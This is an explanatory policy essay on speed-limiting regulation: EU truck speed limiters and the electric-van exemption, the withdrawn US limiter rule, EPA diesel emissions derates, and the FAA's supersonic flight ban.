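The 2002 directive required the Commission to evaluate its effects on safety and traffic. The Commission hired four research organisations, which published their report as *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (Transport & Mobility Leuven, 2013).

The researchers first looked for the effect in historical records. Few countries had kept usable data on truck speeds, and those data showed no clear change. A statistical analysis of accident risk over time also gave no clear evidence of an effect on safety. The researchers attributed this to the data and warned that truck speeds from before the rule might not show how fast trucks would go today without limiters.

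The researchers instead modelled the effect. They used observed speeds to construct distributions of truck speeds with and without limiters, then applied published relationships between speed and accidents to both. They estimated that limiters prevent 9 percent of fatal motorway accidents involving heavy vehicles, or about 50 deaths a year, as well as 4 percent of serious injuries and 3 percent of injury accidents. They also estimated that limiters reduce carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates from heavy vehicles by about 1 percent each. They called the safety results indicative.

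A model of this kind cannot show that the limiters worked, because it assumes that limiters slow trucks down and that slower trucks crash less. It can still estimate the size of the effect, which helps explain why the records showed nothing. By a common rule of thumb in road-safety research, fatal accidents change with the fourth power of average speed. A 9 percent cut in fatal accidents therefore requires average speed to fall by only about 2.3 percent, or roughly 2 km/h, which could easily go undetected in patchy data.

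The accident records had the same difficulty. Road deaths in the EU fell from 24,358 in 2015 to 19,350 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections*. That average fall of about 500 a year, from all causes, is ten times the 50 lives a year that limiters save in the model. The limiters' benefit could therefore be real and still be too small to detect in national totals.

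The evaluation also could not isolate the effect of fitting limiters to the lighter trucks and small buses that the 2002 directive had added. The law had specifically called for an evaluation of that extension, but nobody knows how much it improved safety.

In Britain, the rate at which speed-limited trucks were involved in accidents fell by 26 percent between 1993, when limiters were new there, and 2005. Better brakes, roads and training could account for a decline of that size, and the figure has no comparison group that would rule them out. The decline was about 2.5 percent a year, while American deaths per mile fell by 3.1 percent a year for almost three decades before 1974 without any limiters, though accidents and deaths are different measures and the two periods are far apart.

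### How hauliers and drivers responded

In the 2013 evaluation, governments reported no particular problems applying the directive, apart from a few complaints about administrative and technical costs. The 63 percent of governments that answered the survey had all applied the required speeds and regularly checked compliance. Most checked at roadside inspections or at the yearly roadworthiness test.

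Because a limiter is meant to slow the truck, owners have a lasting motive to tamper with it, and tampering can be simple. If a limiter calculates speed from wheel rotation and is set for tyres 5 percent smaller than the real ones, the truck will do almost 95 km/h when the limiter registers 90. The people the researchers interviewed did not consider fraud a problem, although it did appear in studies from outside the EU.

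The European finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on what officials and industry representatives said, whereas American inspectors in the 1970s and 1980s examined thousands of cars and found emissions tampering in about a fifth of them. Tampering is more likely to be detected in Europe, though, since most heavy trucks also carry a tachograph, which records driving hours and speed. If the record shows 105 km/h on a level motorway, an inspector knows that something is wrong with the limiter. EU negotiators have also provisionally agreed that each country should aim to carry out technical roadside inspections on 5 percent of buses and trucks.

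Other road users bear one cost of the rule when a limited truck overtakes another. Limiters are not identical, and worn tyres and small differences in settings can leave one truck slightly faster than the next. The time to overtake is

$$t = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + G}{v_1 - v_2}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the trucks, $G$ is the total gap that the driver leaves before pulling out and after pulling in, and $v_1 - v_2$ is the difference in speed. Take two trucks of 16.5 metres, with 25 metres of gap at each end. If one does 90 km/h and the other 88, overtaking takes about two and a half minutes and 3.7 km of road. If the first truck could do 100 km/h against 90, it would take 30 seconds. Car drivers queue behind the slower manoeuvre, and the 2013 estimate of lives saved does not put a price on their time.

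Limiters also make truck speeds more uniform, which should give truck drivers less reason to overtake. But cars travel as fast as before, so the speed gap between cars and the fastest trucks widens. Limiters therefore lower average speed but have mixed effects on variation in speed, and the American committee that studied the 55 mph limit could not settle which mattered more.

Some firms could also switch to vans under 3.5 tonnes, which need no limiter. The evaluation found that some countries had seen such a shift, but other rules and trends could have caused it. Switching makes no sense for heavy freight, because a large truck carries about 25 tonnes and a van about one, so replacing one truck would take some 25 vans, each with a driver. Vans are a practical way to avoid the limiter mainly for parcels, tools and other light loads, whose traffic has been growing quickly.

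A shift to vans could also increase road deaths. Collisions involving vans killed 2,630 people in the EU in 2018, or 11 percent of all road deaths, according to *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026), a briefing from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety campaign group. Truck limiters save an estimated 50 lives a year, so even a small growth in van traffic could cancel the benefit. Nobody has shown that limiters caused such growth.

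### Why the rule cost each haulier so little

A slower truck takes longer but burns less fuel. If a truck and its driver cost €40 an hour, slowing from 100 to 90 km/h adds almost seven minutes to each 100 km, which costs €4.44. By the power formula above, it also cuts the energy needed on a level road by about 10 percent. If the truck burns 30 litres per 100 km at 100 km/h and diesel costs €1.40 a litre, that saves €4.20 of fuel. The haulier then loses 24 cents per 100 km.

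These prices are only illustrative. A haulier with an urgent load or cheap diesel would lose more, and one with expensive diesel could save money overall. But the example shows that the limiter can cost a haulier little, even before accounting for competition.

Because every truck on the motorway has the same limit, a haulier that slows down does not lose business to faster rivals, and all hauliers can pass the extra cost on to customers without losing contracts. Similarly, no truck maker can win sales in Europe by offering a truck that cruises at 110 km/h.

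This works only if the rule applies to everyone who competes for the same loads. A Dutch haulier driving through Germany and France competes with Polish and Spanish ones, so a rule in one country alone would have favoured trucks registered elsewhere. Transport & Mobility Leuven considered this level playing field the main argument for the EU to stay involved in speed policy. Shippers can still turn to trains or barges, but these were already slower or less flexible for most goods, and a loss of 10 km/h on the motorway does little to change that.

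### Electric vans and the 3.5-tonne line

The EU requires speed limiters on goods vehicles with a maximum mass above 3.5 tonnes. A 3.5-tonne diesel van needs no limiter, but an electric van that does the same job with the same payload can exceed the threshold because of its battery. The electric van then counts as a truck and must be limited to 90 km/h.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting electric vans between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes from the speed limiter requirement, as part of a package to simplify the rules for the car industry. *EU automotive omnibus* (Ragonnaud and Wainstain, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, summarises the package. One regulation requires manufacturers to fit the limiter, and the 1992 directive forbids using a vehicle without one, so both must be amended before the vans can legally be driven without limiters.

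The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) uses industry figures to put the cost of a limiter at €700, plus €250 for fitting. It estimates that the exemption would save between €224 million and €783 million from 2027 to 2029, with 78 percent going to small and medium-sized firms. At €950 a van, the estimate for 2027 alone corresponds to about 60,000 to 210,000 vans.

These savings come entirely from compliance equipment. The document notes that diesel vans can drive faster than their electric equivalents, but it puts no value on the time electric vans lose as a result. It also lists the effect on safety as neutral, with no estimate of crashes.

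Seven of the national authorities that approve vehicles for sale told the Commission that removing limiters would harm safety. The Commission answered that modern vans have driver-assistance systems that did not exist in 2002, including intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the vehicle. It also pointed out that people with an ordinary car licence must have held it for two years before they may drive these vans.

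Neither answer fully replaces the limiter. Intelligent speed assistance can be as mild as a warning, which a driver can ignore. Transport & Mobility Leuven did find that such systems would improve safety more than other options for both trucks and vans, especially when they gave the driver active feedback instead of only information. Crash testing also has a gap, because the rear and side impact tests for vans up to 3.5 tonnes do not apply to the heavier class. An exempt electric van could therefore travel at a diesel van's speed without having passed all of a diesel van's tests. The Commission expects other tests, such as those of the cab and of electrical safety, to make up for this.

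ETSC wants the exemption deleted. It argues that safety rules should follow a vehicle's mass and risk, whatever powers it, because a heavier vehicle hits harder. The strength of this argument depends on what buyers would have driven without the exemption. At 130 km/h, a 4.25-tonne electric van carries 21 percent more kinetic energy than a 3.5-tonne diesel van at the same speed, so the added danger is modest if the exemption leads people to replace diesel vans with electric ones. For buyers who would have bought an electric van anyway, the right comparison is with the same van limited to 90 km/h, which carries less than half as much energy as it would at 130 km/h.

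The Commission and ETSC also disagree about what the 3.5-tonne line is for. The Commission saw weight as a convenient way to tell trucks from tradesmen's vans until batteries made it misleading, whereas ETSC considers weight part of the hazard. Requiring limiters on diesel vans too could satisfy both, because it would remove the disadvantage of electric vans without letting any vehicle go faster. Transport & Environment's *MEPs vote to limit the speed of vans* reported that the Parliament's environment committee had voted to cap vans at 120 km/h, but diesel vans still have no such cap. The campaign group expected a cap to encourage smaller engines and cut vans' average fuel use by at least 6 percent.

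Changing which vehicles a rule covers creates new borderline cases. The Commission's draft directive exempts vans "propelled by means of electricity", while its staff document quotes a version with the word "exclusively" added, which determines whether plug-in hybrids qualify. In the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IX (Automotive)*, a discussion note, Cyprus asked the other governments which version they wanted and why. Plug-in hybrids have some claim to the exemption if the reason for it is battery weight, since they carry both a battery and an engine, but less if the reason is to promote zero-emission vans.

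The Netherlands also found an oddity in the parallel plan to let governments exempt these vans from tachographs on domestic trips. According to its comment in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IX* (2026), electric vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes that cross borders need a tachograph from July 2026, while larger ones used only for domestic trips would not need one.

The Council and the Parliament have both kept the exemption so far. In March 2026 the Council's presidency circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2026). It would let owners remove limiters from electric vans that already have them, subject to national rules, and give governments six months instead of three to change their laws. Later that year three committees of the Parliament adopted their own version of the wider package by 105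 votes to 39, with 21 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*). Their version would require periodic evaluation of the exemption. The full Parliament was due to vote on its negotiating position in December 2026, after which the two institutions would still have to agree on a final text.

Periodic evaluation is a sensible condition, but it will face the same problem that stopped the researchers in 2013 unless governments start recording speeds and crashes separately for this weight class. Otherwise, an evaluation in 2030 could again find no clear effect, and nobody would know whether the exemption was harmless or the data were poor.

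### The American rule that never took effect

The United States considered a similar rule for nine years and then dropped it. In 2016 NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking firms, proposed limiters on new vehicles heavier than 26,000 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes). They asked for comments on maximum speeds from 60 to 68 mph. In 2022 FMCSA announced a different plan, which would have required trucking firms to set a limit in their trucks' existing engine computers. The agencies withdrew both plans on 24 July 2025 and explained why in FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025).

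Their original estimates were favourable. They expected a 65 mph limit to save 63 to 214 lives a year, valued at $716 million to $2.4 billion, and another $848 million a year in fuel and emissions. Estimated annual costs ranged from $209 million to $1.56 billion, depending on the speed chosen.

By 2025 the agencies no longer trusted these figures. The estimate of lives saved included the effect of limiters on the severity of crashes, but not on their number. Slower trucks might avoid some collisions, but more cars might run into the back of them, and the agencies could not say which effect was larger. Automatic emergency braking would also prevent some of the crashes that the estimate credited to limiters. The agencies considered foreign studies, but were not convinced that limiters had caused the changes in crash rates, or that drivers and trucks abroad were similar enough to American ones.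 They also raised concerns about federalism. Michigan's transport department, for example, had objected that the rule would amount to a national speed limit for trucks and override state law.

Some of these doubts are fair, especially the one about the number of crashes. Emergency braking is a weaker reason to do nothing, because fewer than half of new heavy trucks had it in 2020, and a truck that brakes automatically still stops sooner from 65 mph than from 75. The agencies were also demanding better evidence than the EU has ever had for its own rule. The EU already had limiters on heavy trucks and kept them despite the lack of a clear effect in the data, while similar uncertainty was enough to stop the United States from requiring them.

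FMCSA received 15,638 public comments on its 2022 plan. More than 15,000 opposed it, and about 300 gave some support. The comments show who cared most, but they don't measure overall public opinion, because people who expect to lose from a rule have more reason to write.

Large firms had asked for the rule. The American Trucking Associations, the main trade body, petitioned for it, as did the carrier Schneider National and nine other members. Many large carriers already limited their trucks to save fuel, so a rule would have slowed their faster rivals but changed little for them. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who own their trucks, argued that limiters would tire drivers, add to congestion and cut incomes, which was also the owner-drivers' complaint about the 55 mph limit.

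The division had exceptions. UPS, one of the country's largest fleets, was among those who warned that differences in speed could make roads less safe. The American Trucking Associations later argued for a higher limit of 70 mph for trucks with automatic braking.

The agencies also noted that firms can use the limiters already built into their trucks, and that many do. The bus company Coach USA told them in 2016 that it had limited its buses to 68 mph for about ten years. But voluntary use does not reach the drivers a rule would affect most. A firm that saves money by going slower has probably set its limiters already, and the trucks still doing 75 mph belong mostly to people who gain from the higher speed.

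Voluntary use provides some evidence on safety. A comparison of 20 American carriers, sponsored by FMCSA and published in 2012, found that trucks with active limiters had about half the rate of the kinds of crash that a limiter might prevent. But the trucks were not assigned limiters at random. A firm that limits its trucks probably also hires more carefully, replaces its trucks sooner and watches its drivers more closely. Suppose careful firms have four such crashes a year for every 100 trucks, with or without limiters, and other firms have eight. If only the careful firms fit limiters, trucks with limiters will have half the crash rate of the others even though the limiters have no effect.

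Better evidence would come from a firm that first fitted limiters to a randomly chosen group of its trucks, so that the trucks with and without limiters had the same managers and routes. Even that would only measure how a few slower trucks fare among faster ones. If every truck on the road had a limiter, trucks would differ less in speed, overtaking would take longer, and the effect on crashes could be larger or smaller than in a single fleet.

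## American diesel trucks that slow down when their emissions system fails

Most American diesel trucks built since 2010 have software that "derates" them, cutting their power or speed, only when the emissions system fails or appears to fail. European speed limiters, by contrast, hold trucks below 90 km/h all the time. Until recently, a derate could limit a truck to 5 mph within hours. Regulators meant derates to penalize neglect, but the rule also affected operators who had done nothing wrong. The EPA eased derates in 2025 and proposed in July 2026 to abolish them on new engines. By late November 2026 it had not issued a final rule.

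### A catalyst that needs refilling

A diesel engine runs with more air than its fuel needs, so its exhaust always contains spare oxygen. The three-way catalyst that cleaned up petrol cars cannot remove nitrogen oxides from such exhaust. Truck makers met the 2010 limits mostly with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses a separate chemical. A pump sprays diesel exhaust fluid (DEF), which is 32.5 percent urea and the rest purified water, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, and on the catalyst the ammonia turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water:

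$$\mathrm{CO(NH_2)_2 + H_2O \rightarrow 2\,NH_3 + CO_2}$$

$$\mathrm{4\,NO + 4\,NH_3 + O_2 \rightarrow 4\,N_2 + 6\,H_2O}$$

Like the three-way catalyst, SCR leaves engineers free to tune the engine for power, so the driver loses no performance while the system works.

The driver has to keep buying diesel exhaust fluid (DEF). NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which the Natural Resources Defense Council filed with seven other environmental groups, puts the price at $3.50 a gallon and estimates that a gallon treats about 50 gallons of diesel. A truck that covers 100,000 miles a year at 7 miles per gallon would need about 286 gallons of fluid, costing about $1,000. That is a small part of the cost of running a truck, but the driver gets nothing for it. If no software intervened, a truck with an empty DEF tank would pull just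 as well, but the groups say its emissions of nitrogen oxides could rise by as much as 100 times.

Federal inspectors had struggled to stop owners from tampering with petrol cars, so regulators wanted a safeguard that did not depend on catching people. A derate needs no inspector, because the truck detects the problem and slows itself down. It also protects honest hauliers by making competitors that might skip the fluid and repairs pay for them too.

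### Penalties for operators who had complied

Before August 2025, trucks could drop to 5 mph four hours after a fault, and tractors and other off-road machines could drop to idling. Four hours at 60 mph is 240 miles, which is usually enough to find a truck stop that sells diesel exhaust fluid. But the software treated a failed sensor much like an empty fluid tank. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA moves to roll back parts of 2027 low-NOx rule* points out that a defective sensor could trigger a slowdown even when the SCR system was working. The driver then needed a part and a technician, and a dealer 60 miles away is a twelve-hour drive at 5 mph.

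Many of the complaints concerned the urea quality sensor, which checks that the tank holds the right mixture. In early 2026 the EPA demanded failure data from 14 manufacturers. According to FreightWaves' *DEF sensors no longer required on trucks, other diesel equipment*, the agency's preliminary review of the warranty records suggested that these sensors were a significant source of both warranty claims and derates, but the agency did not say what share of derates they caused. Cold weather also caused problems, because the mixture freezes at 12°F (−11°C). NFIB (2026), a small-business lobby group, described drivers and tractor operators stranded in remote places without phone service.

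Even a fairly reliable sensor can produce mostly false alarms when nearly everyone complies. Let $c$ be the share of trucks whose operators let the tank run dry in a year, and $f$ the share of the other trucks on which a sensor wrongly reports a fault. Leaving real breakdowns aside, the share of derates that fall on compliant operators is

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + c}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 trucks, ten run out of diesel exhaust fluid and about 50 others have a false alarm. Then 83 percent of derates hit operators who had fluid in the tank. If a harsher penalty leads all but one of the 1,000 operators to refill on time, and the false alarm rate stays the same, that share rises to 98 percent. The more effective the penalty is, the larger the share of derates caused by false alarms. Operators see the false alarms but not the empty tanks that the penalty prevented.

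The only figures for the cost of false alarms come from the Small Business Administration (SBA), whose head was promoting the changes. It estimated that shutdowns from faulty sensors cost farmers $4.4 billion a year, and that dropping the sensor would save Americans $13.79 billion a year. Seven months earlier, it had estimated that letting farm machinery work for up to 100 hours after a fault, instead of four, would save family farms only $727 million a year. The two farm estimates are hard to reconcile because the earlier change should already have prevented much of the loss from sudden shutdowns. The costs to individual operators are easier to believe than the national totals.

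### The retreat, from 5 mph to a warning light

The EPA had been easing derates for some time. According to the EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid*, a 2014 rule let makers of off-road engines give operators temporary relief from emission controls in emergencies. In 2022 the agency finalised a rule that set gentler derates for new highway trucks from model year 2027 and required manufacturers to share more diagnostic data with owners and independent repairers.

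Those changes did little for trucks already on the road. By law the EPA cannot order manufacturers to modify vehicles in use, so in August 2025 it issued voluntary guidance asking them to update the software. EPA (2025) set out the new timetable for each type of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Before | August 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 5 mph after 4 hours | 15% less torque after 650 miles or 10 hours, 30% less after 4,200 miles or 80 hours, 25 mph after 8,400 miles or 160 hours |
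| Coaches | 5 mph after 4 hours | 10% less torque after 3,000 miles or 40 hours, 50 mph after 10,500 miles or 200 hours |
| Large pickups and diesel cars | 5 mph after 4 hours | 45 mph after 4,200 miles or 80 hours |
| Tractors and other off-road machines | idling only after 4 hours | 25% less torque after 36 hours, 50% less after 100 hours |

The EPA's release gives "100 hours" for the first step on heavy trucks. That must be an error, because the second step comes at 80 hours, and Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks* gives 10. The EPA said the final step comes after about four work weeks. A long-haul driver who covers 2,500 miles a week would reach 8,400 miles in a little over three weeks, which is still ample time to replace a sensor.

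Manufacturers took months to respond. Daimler Truck North America began updating about 330,000 trucks in February 2026. Transport Topics' *EPA proposes end to DEF derates to mixed reception* reports that Cummins and Paccar announced their updates on 6 July, and that the Cummins offer covered more than 1.5 million engines.

In March 2026 the EPA told manufacturers in new guidance that they could remove the urea quality sensor and rely on sensors that measure nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. The urea sensor checked an input to the emissions system, so it could stop a truck whose exhaust was clean. A nitrogen oxide sensor can also fail, but it measures the pollution that the rule is meant to limit. FreightWaves reported the change as the end of a requirement, while the EPA said that existing regulations already allowed the switch. If the EPA is right, part of the problem came from how manufacturers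 had chosen to comply, or from what they thought the agency would accept.

On 9 July the EPA went much further, announcing a proposal to replace derates and speed restrictions with visible or audible alerts on new highway engines and new off-road equipment (EPA, 2026). The operator could keep driving normally until the repair. The change would start with model year 2029, according to *Not all stakeholders onboard with EPA's DEF derate rules, warranty easement* (Cannon, 2026). The agency also asked whether manufacturers should be able to make the same change on trucks already in use.

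The headline saving of $12 billion has little to do with derates. The EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), a fact sheet, attributes the lower cost of new trucks to shorter emissions warranties, which are also part of the proposal. The EPA counted the reduction in time operators lose to derates as an additional benefit, outside the total.

The public comment period lasted 45 days. Fleets were still waiting for a final rule on 16 November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026). On 24 November, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) still described manufacturers as preparing for "down-to-the-wire" rules. Some buyers had put off ordering trucks. Daimler's North American orders fell from more than 59,000 in the first quarter to about 29,400 in the third, and its executives partly blamed uncertainty over the 2027 engines and the penalties for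 engines that miss the limits, according to FleetOwner's *Despite order delays, Daimler plans no significant Q1 downshift* (2026). Derates probably had little to do with those delays, since they barely affect the price of a truck.

### Who objected

The truck stops and fuel marketers that sell the fluid asked the EPA to wait. David Fialkov, who speaks for their trade groups NATSO and SIGMA, argued that the 2025 and 2026 guidance would remove most unnecessary derates if given time to reach the market. He warned that abolition could confuse customers, make the fluid harder to find and raise its price. His members would lose sales if trucks stopped using the fluid, but his point about timing holds regardless, because Cummins and Paccar had announced their new software only three days before the proposal.

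The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which had fought speed limiters, welcomed relief from derates but objected to the shorter warranties. It wanted to keep the 450,000-mile emissions warranty due to start with model year 2027, because its members pay for breakdowns themselves. The two changes would reinforce each other, since owners would have to pay for more repairs and no derate would force them to make those repairs. CALSTART, a group that promotes cleaner transport, objected that durability, warranty and derate rules make engines perform on the road as they do in tests.

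The largest carriers were more favourable. The American Trucking Associations applauded the proposal, but its energy and environment chief, Patrick Kelly, also asked for a balanced approach that preserved environmental progress.

NRDC and its partners made the most detailed case against the change. They called derates the main way to ensure that trucks comply, and modelled what would happen if some heavy trucks ran without diesel exhaust fluid between 2027 and 2055.

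| Share of trucks without fluid | Extra nitrogen oxides (million tons) | Increase in expected emissions | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4–4.3 | 21–38% | 16,200–37,300 |
| 10% | 12.2–21.4 | 108–189% | 81,000–186,500 |
| 20% | 23.8–42.0 | 211–372% | 156,000–347,000 |

The ranges come partly from using two assumptions about how much an untreated engine emits, and some of the totals stop at 2050. The damage rises almost in proportion to the share of trucks without fluid, so that share matters most in the model. The groups chose 2, 10 and 20 percent as scenarios and did not forecast which was most likely. Most large fleets would probably keep buying the fluid, which costs about $1,000 a year per truck. Owners of old trucks that need expensive repairs have more reason to ignore the alert.

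The EPA says the proposal would keep nearly 90 percent of the reductions it had expected from the rule it is amending. Emissions from heavy vehicles in 2055 would be 42 percent lower than without that rule. The environmental groups reply that the agency never estimated how many trucks would run without fluid. Emissions would have to rise by 72 percent to cancel the 42 percent reduction. In the groups' model, each percentage point of trucks without fluid raises emissions by roughly 10 to 19 percent, so by a rough calculation, 4 to 7 percent of trucks would be enough. The true threshold may be lower, because this calculation applies an average for 2027 to 2055 to the final year, when the fleet would be cleaner and each untreated truck would raise emissions by a larger percentage.

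### Tampering with diesel emissions systems

Some owners had already removed the controls. In 2020 the EPA's enforcement staff estimated that this had happened to more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, roughly 15 percent of those built with emissions controls. They expected the altered pickups to emit about 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, or about a ton each. Because the estimate drew on evidence from enforcement cases, it is less direct than the roadside inspections of petrol cars in the 1970s and 1980s. It also does not cover the heavy trucks that carry most freight.

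The figure also doesn't show how much derates contributed. Pickup owners had other reasons to remove the controls, such as power, fuel economy and the cost of repairs. But a derate that strands a truck with a full tank gives even an owner who is willing to comply a reason to remove the system that caused it.

Environmental groups expect the opposite effect, because without derates an owner could neglect the emissions system and lose nothing. Both effects are plausible. Owners who were tired of false alarms would lose a motive to tamper with the system, while owners who never wanted to pay for the fluid could ignore the alert and keep driving. Because the second group would not need to tamper, a survey might show less tampering even as the air got worse.

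In February 2026 the EPA also confirmed that farmers and other owners of off-road diesel equipment could repair their emissions systems without breaking the Clean Air Act. In July it told manufacturers to give owners of all vehicles the same repair information that the manufacturers' own service centres get, on reasonable terms. The guidance does not cover proprietary software code, and the EPA still requires manufacturers to design the system so that operators cannot easily bypass it. Easier repairs should reduce tampering by owners who only want a working truck, and they also shorten each derate.

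### False alarms or a new administration?

One explanation for the retreat is that false alarms turned operators who were willing to comply into opponents of the rule, and their opposition succeeded. The other is that a new administration, hostile to environmental regulation, took office in January 2025. It withdrew the plans for truck speed limiters that July and announced the first derate guidance three weeks later at the Iowa State Fair, where the head of the Small Business Administration blamed "Green New Scam regulations" for farmers' costs.

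The change of administration does not fully explain the gentler derates, because the previous administration's EPA had already softened them in the 2022 rule. The agency describes that change as a direct response to users' complaints, and Heavy Duty Trucking noted in 2025 that the rule had promised a more "balanced approach" to derates. New trucks would therefore have had gentler derates from model year 2027 whoever won the 2024 election. The manufacturers' warranty records are better evidence than a speech at a state fair, although the public has only the EPA's summary of them.

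False alarms alone do not explain the EPA's proposal to abolish derates. By March 2026 the agency had given truck drivers several weeks to make repairs and had told manufacturers how to replace the troublesome sensor. If false alarms were the whole problem, the natural next step was to see whether these measures worked. Instead, in July the agency proposed ending derates for empty tanks and real faults as well as for false alarms. The 2022 rule had kept derates in a milder form, so the change of administration probably had much to do with the proposal to end them.

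In August 2025 the American Trucking Associations, two other national groups and 49 state associations asked the same administration's EPA to postpone the 2027 nitrogen oxide rule until 2031. The agency declined, according to Overdrive's *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'*. The proposal of July 2026 keeps the rule's limits, which require an 80 percent cut in nitrogen oxides, according to Overdrive's *EPA to end DEF derates, roll back emissions warranty reg*. Keeping the limits shows less restraint than it seems to, because a limit on a new engine controls pollution over the truck's life only if the owner keeps the fluid tank full and the system in repair, and derates were the strongest incentive to do so.

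Some supporters of the changes want to protect them from the next administration. In October 2026 NFIB endorsed a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9618, that would create a ten-year safe harbour for the EPA's 2025 and 2026 measures. NFIB says the bill would limit reductions in engine performance, improve monitoring and let independent technicians service the equipment. Limiting these reductions is closer to the 2022 rule than to the July proposal. Democratic support for the bill suggests that complaints about false alarms reached well beyond the administration's party.

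## The 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. It wanted to protect people on the ground from sonic booms, but it limited speed instead of noise, so the rule would also have barred a supersonic plane that nobody could hear. In July 2026 the FAA proposed to limit the boom instead. The EPA had made a similar change for diesel trucks that March, when it let manufacturers measure the exhaust instead of checking the fluid in the tank.

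### What a sonic boom is

A plane flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which are nearly instant jumps in air pressure, along its whole length. These usually merge into two on the way down, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people below hear a crack like thunder. A plane's Mach number is its speed divided by the local speed of sound, so any speed above Mach 1 is supersonic.

The boom follows the plane for as long as it stays supersonic. The physicist William Shurcliff, who campaigned against supersonic airliners, estimated in 1970 that the boom covered a strip 40 to 60 miles wide. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* puts the boom of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, at 0.014 pounds per square inch, which is about 2 pounds per square foot (psf), or a tenth of one percent of normal air pressure. The increase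 is small, but it arrives within a few thousandths of a second and pushes on every wall and window of a house at once.

In February 1964 the FAA began a six-month trial of sonic booms over Oklahoma City, with eight a day starting at 7 am. It received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage. In a University of Chicago survey, the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent during the trial, and the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent. The FAA presented the 73 percent as good news, although tolerance was falling and airlines would have kept flying for much longer than six months.

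### A limit on speed

The FAA proposed the ban in April 1970 and adopted it in March 1973. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the notice that proposes to replace the ban, researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce a limit on them. A speed limit of Mach 1 avoided both problems. The agency said at the time that it did not object to supersonic speed as such, and that planes might one day fly that fast without a boom reaching the ground.

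The ban therefore worked like an intended loss, although the FAA knew that speed was only the source of the hazard. Restoring the lost speed in 1973 would have brought back the sonic booms. Whether supersonic flight would always cause them depended on engineering.

The FAA could authorise individual supersonic flights, but only in limited areas and for purposes such as testing. It lists four authorisations, to Scaled Composites in 2003, Gulfstream in 2010, Boom Supersonic in 2024 and Hermeus in 2026. In 1978 it also prohibited supersonic planes flying to or from American airports from causing sonic booms on American soil while they were over the sea.

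### Did the ban stop development?

Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976. It cruised at Mach 2 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but according to Popular Science the ban left it flying mainly over oceans. Its only operators were British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time. It retired in 2003, and no civil successor has entered service. The space agency NASA did much of the research on quieter booms, and companies such as Gulfstream and Boom Supersonic did some.

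Congressman Troy Nehls, who sponsored a bill to end the ban, blames FAA regulations for holding back American supersonic flight for decades (Office of Congressman Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026).

The American supersonic airliner programme failed two years before the FAA adopted the ban. President Kennedy committed the country to building the plane in 1963, and Boeing won the contract in 1966. Congress cut off the money in 1971. Economists had doubted that the plane would ever pay for itself, and atmospheric scientists had warned that its exhaust could damage the ozone layer.

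The ban may still have contributed to the SST's cancellation, because the FAA had published its proposal a year before Congress voted. In 1971, there was already reason to expect that the plane would have to fly below the speed of sound over land. Public anger about sonic booms also contributed to both the vote and the ban. If Congress had kept funding the plane, the same anger would probably have made the ban more valuable to people on the ground and more expensive for Boeing.

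Ocean routes are a better test, since the ban never stopped planes from flying supersonic far out at sea. Airlines could have bought a successor to Concorde for those routes, but nobody built one. Fuel was probably one reason. Oil prices had jumped before Concorde entered service, and the environmental law group Earthjustice says that supersonic planes burn seven to nine times more fuel than regular ones. Earthjustice opposes lifting the ban and does not say whether its figure is per flight or per passenger, so the exact multiple is uncertain. But even a plane that burns three times as much fuel per passenger needs travellers who will pay a great deal to save a few hours.

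But the ban also made supersonic airliners less profitable to build for ocean routes, because the manufacturer had to recover its development costs from fewer sales. Suppose an airliner costs $10 billion to develop. If the manufacturer can sell only 50 planes, for ocean routes, each has to recover $200 million of that cost, compared with $40 million if it could sell 250 because the plane could also fly at supersonic speed over land.

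Makers also faced unsettled rules on noise near airports. In 1978 the FAA said it would not certify a future supersonic plane that failed the standards for ordinary jets, but it set no standards specific to supersonic planes. It proposed some in 1990, withdrew them in 1994, proposed others in 2020 and then turned to negotiating an international standard. A firm starting a design in 1995 could not know exactly how loud its plane would be allowed to be on take-off.

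The ban probably discouraged a successor to Concorde, but it is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because fuel and development costs were a problem for such a plane on every route.

### A limit on the boom

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December that year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). On 2 July 2026 the FAA published a proposal that would let a civil aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom's pressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 psf, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's.

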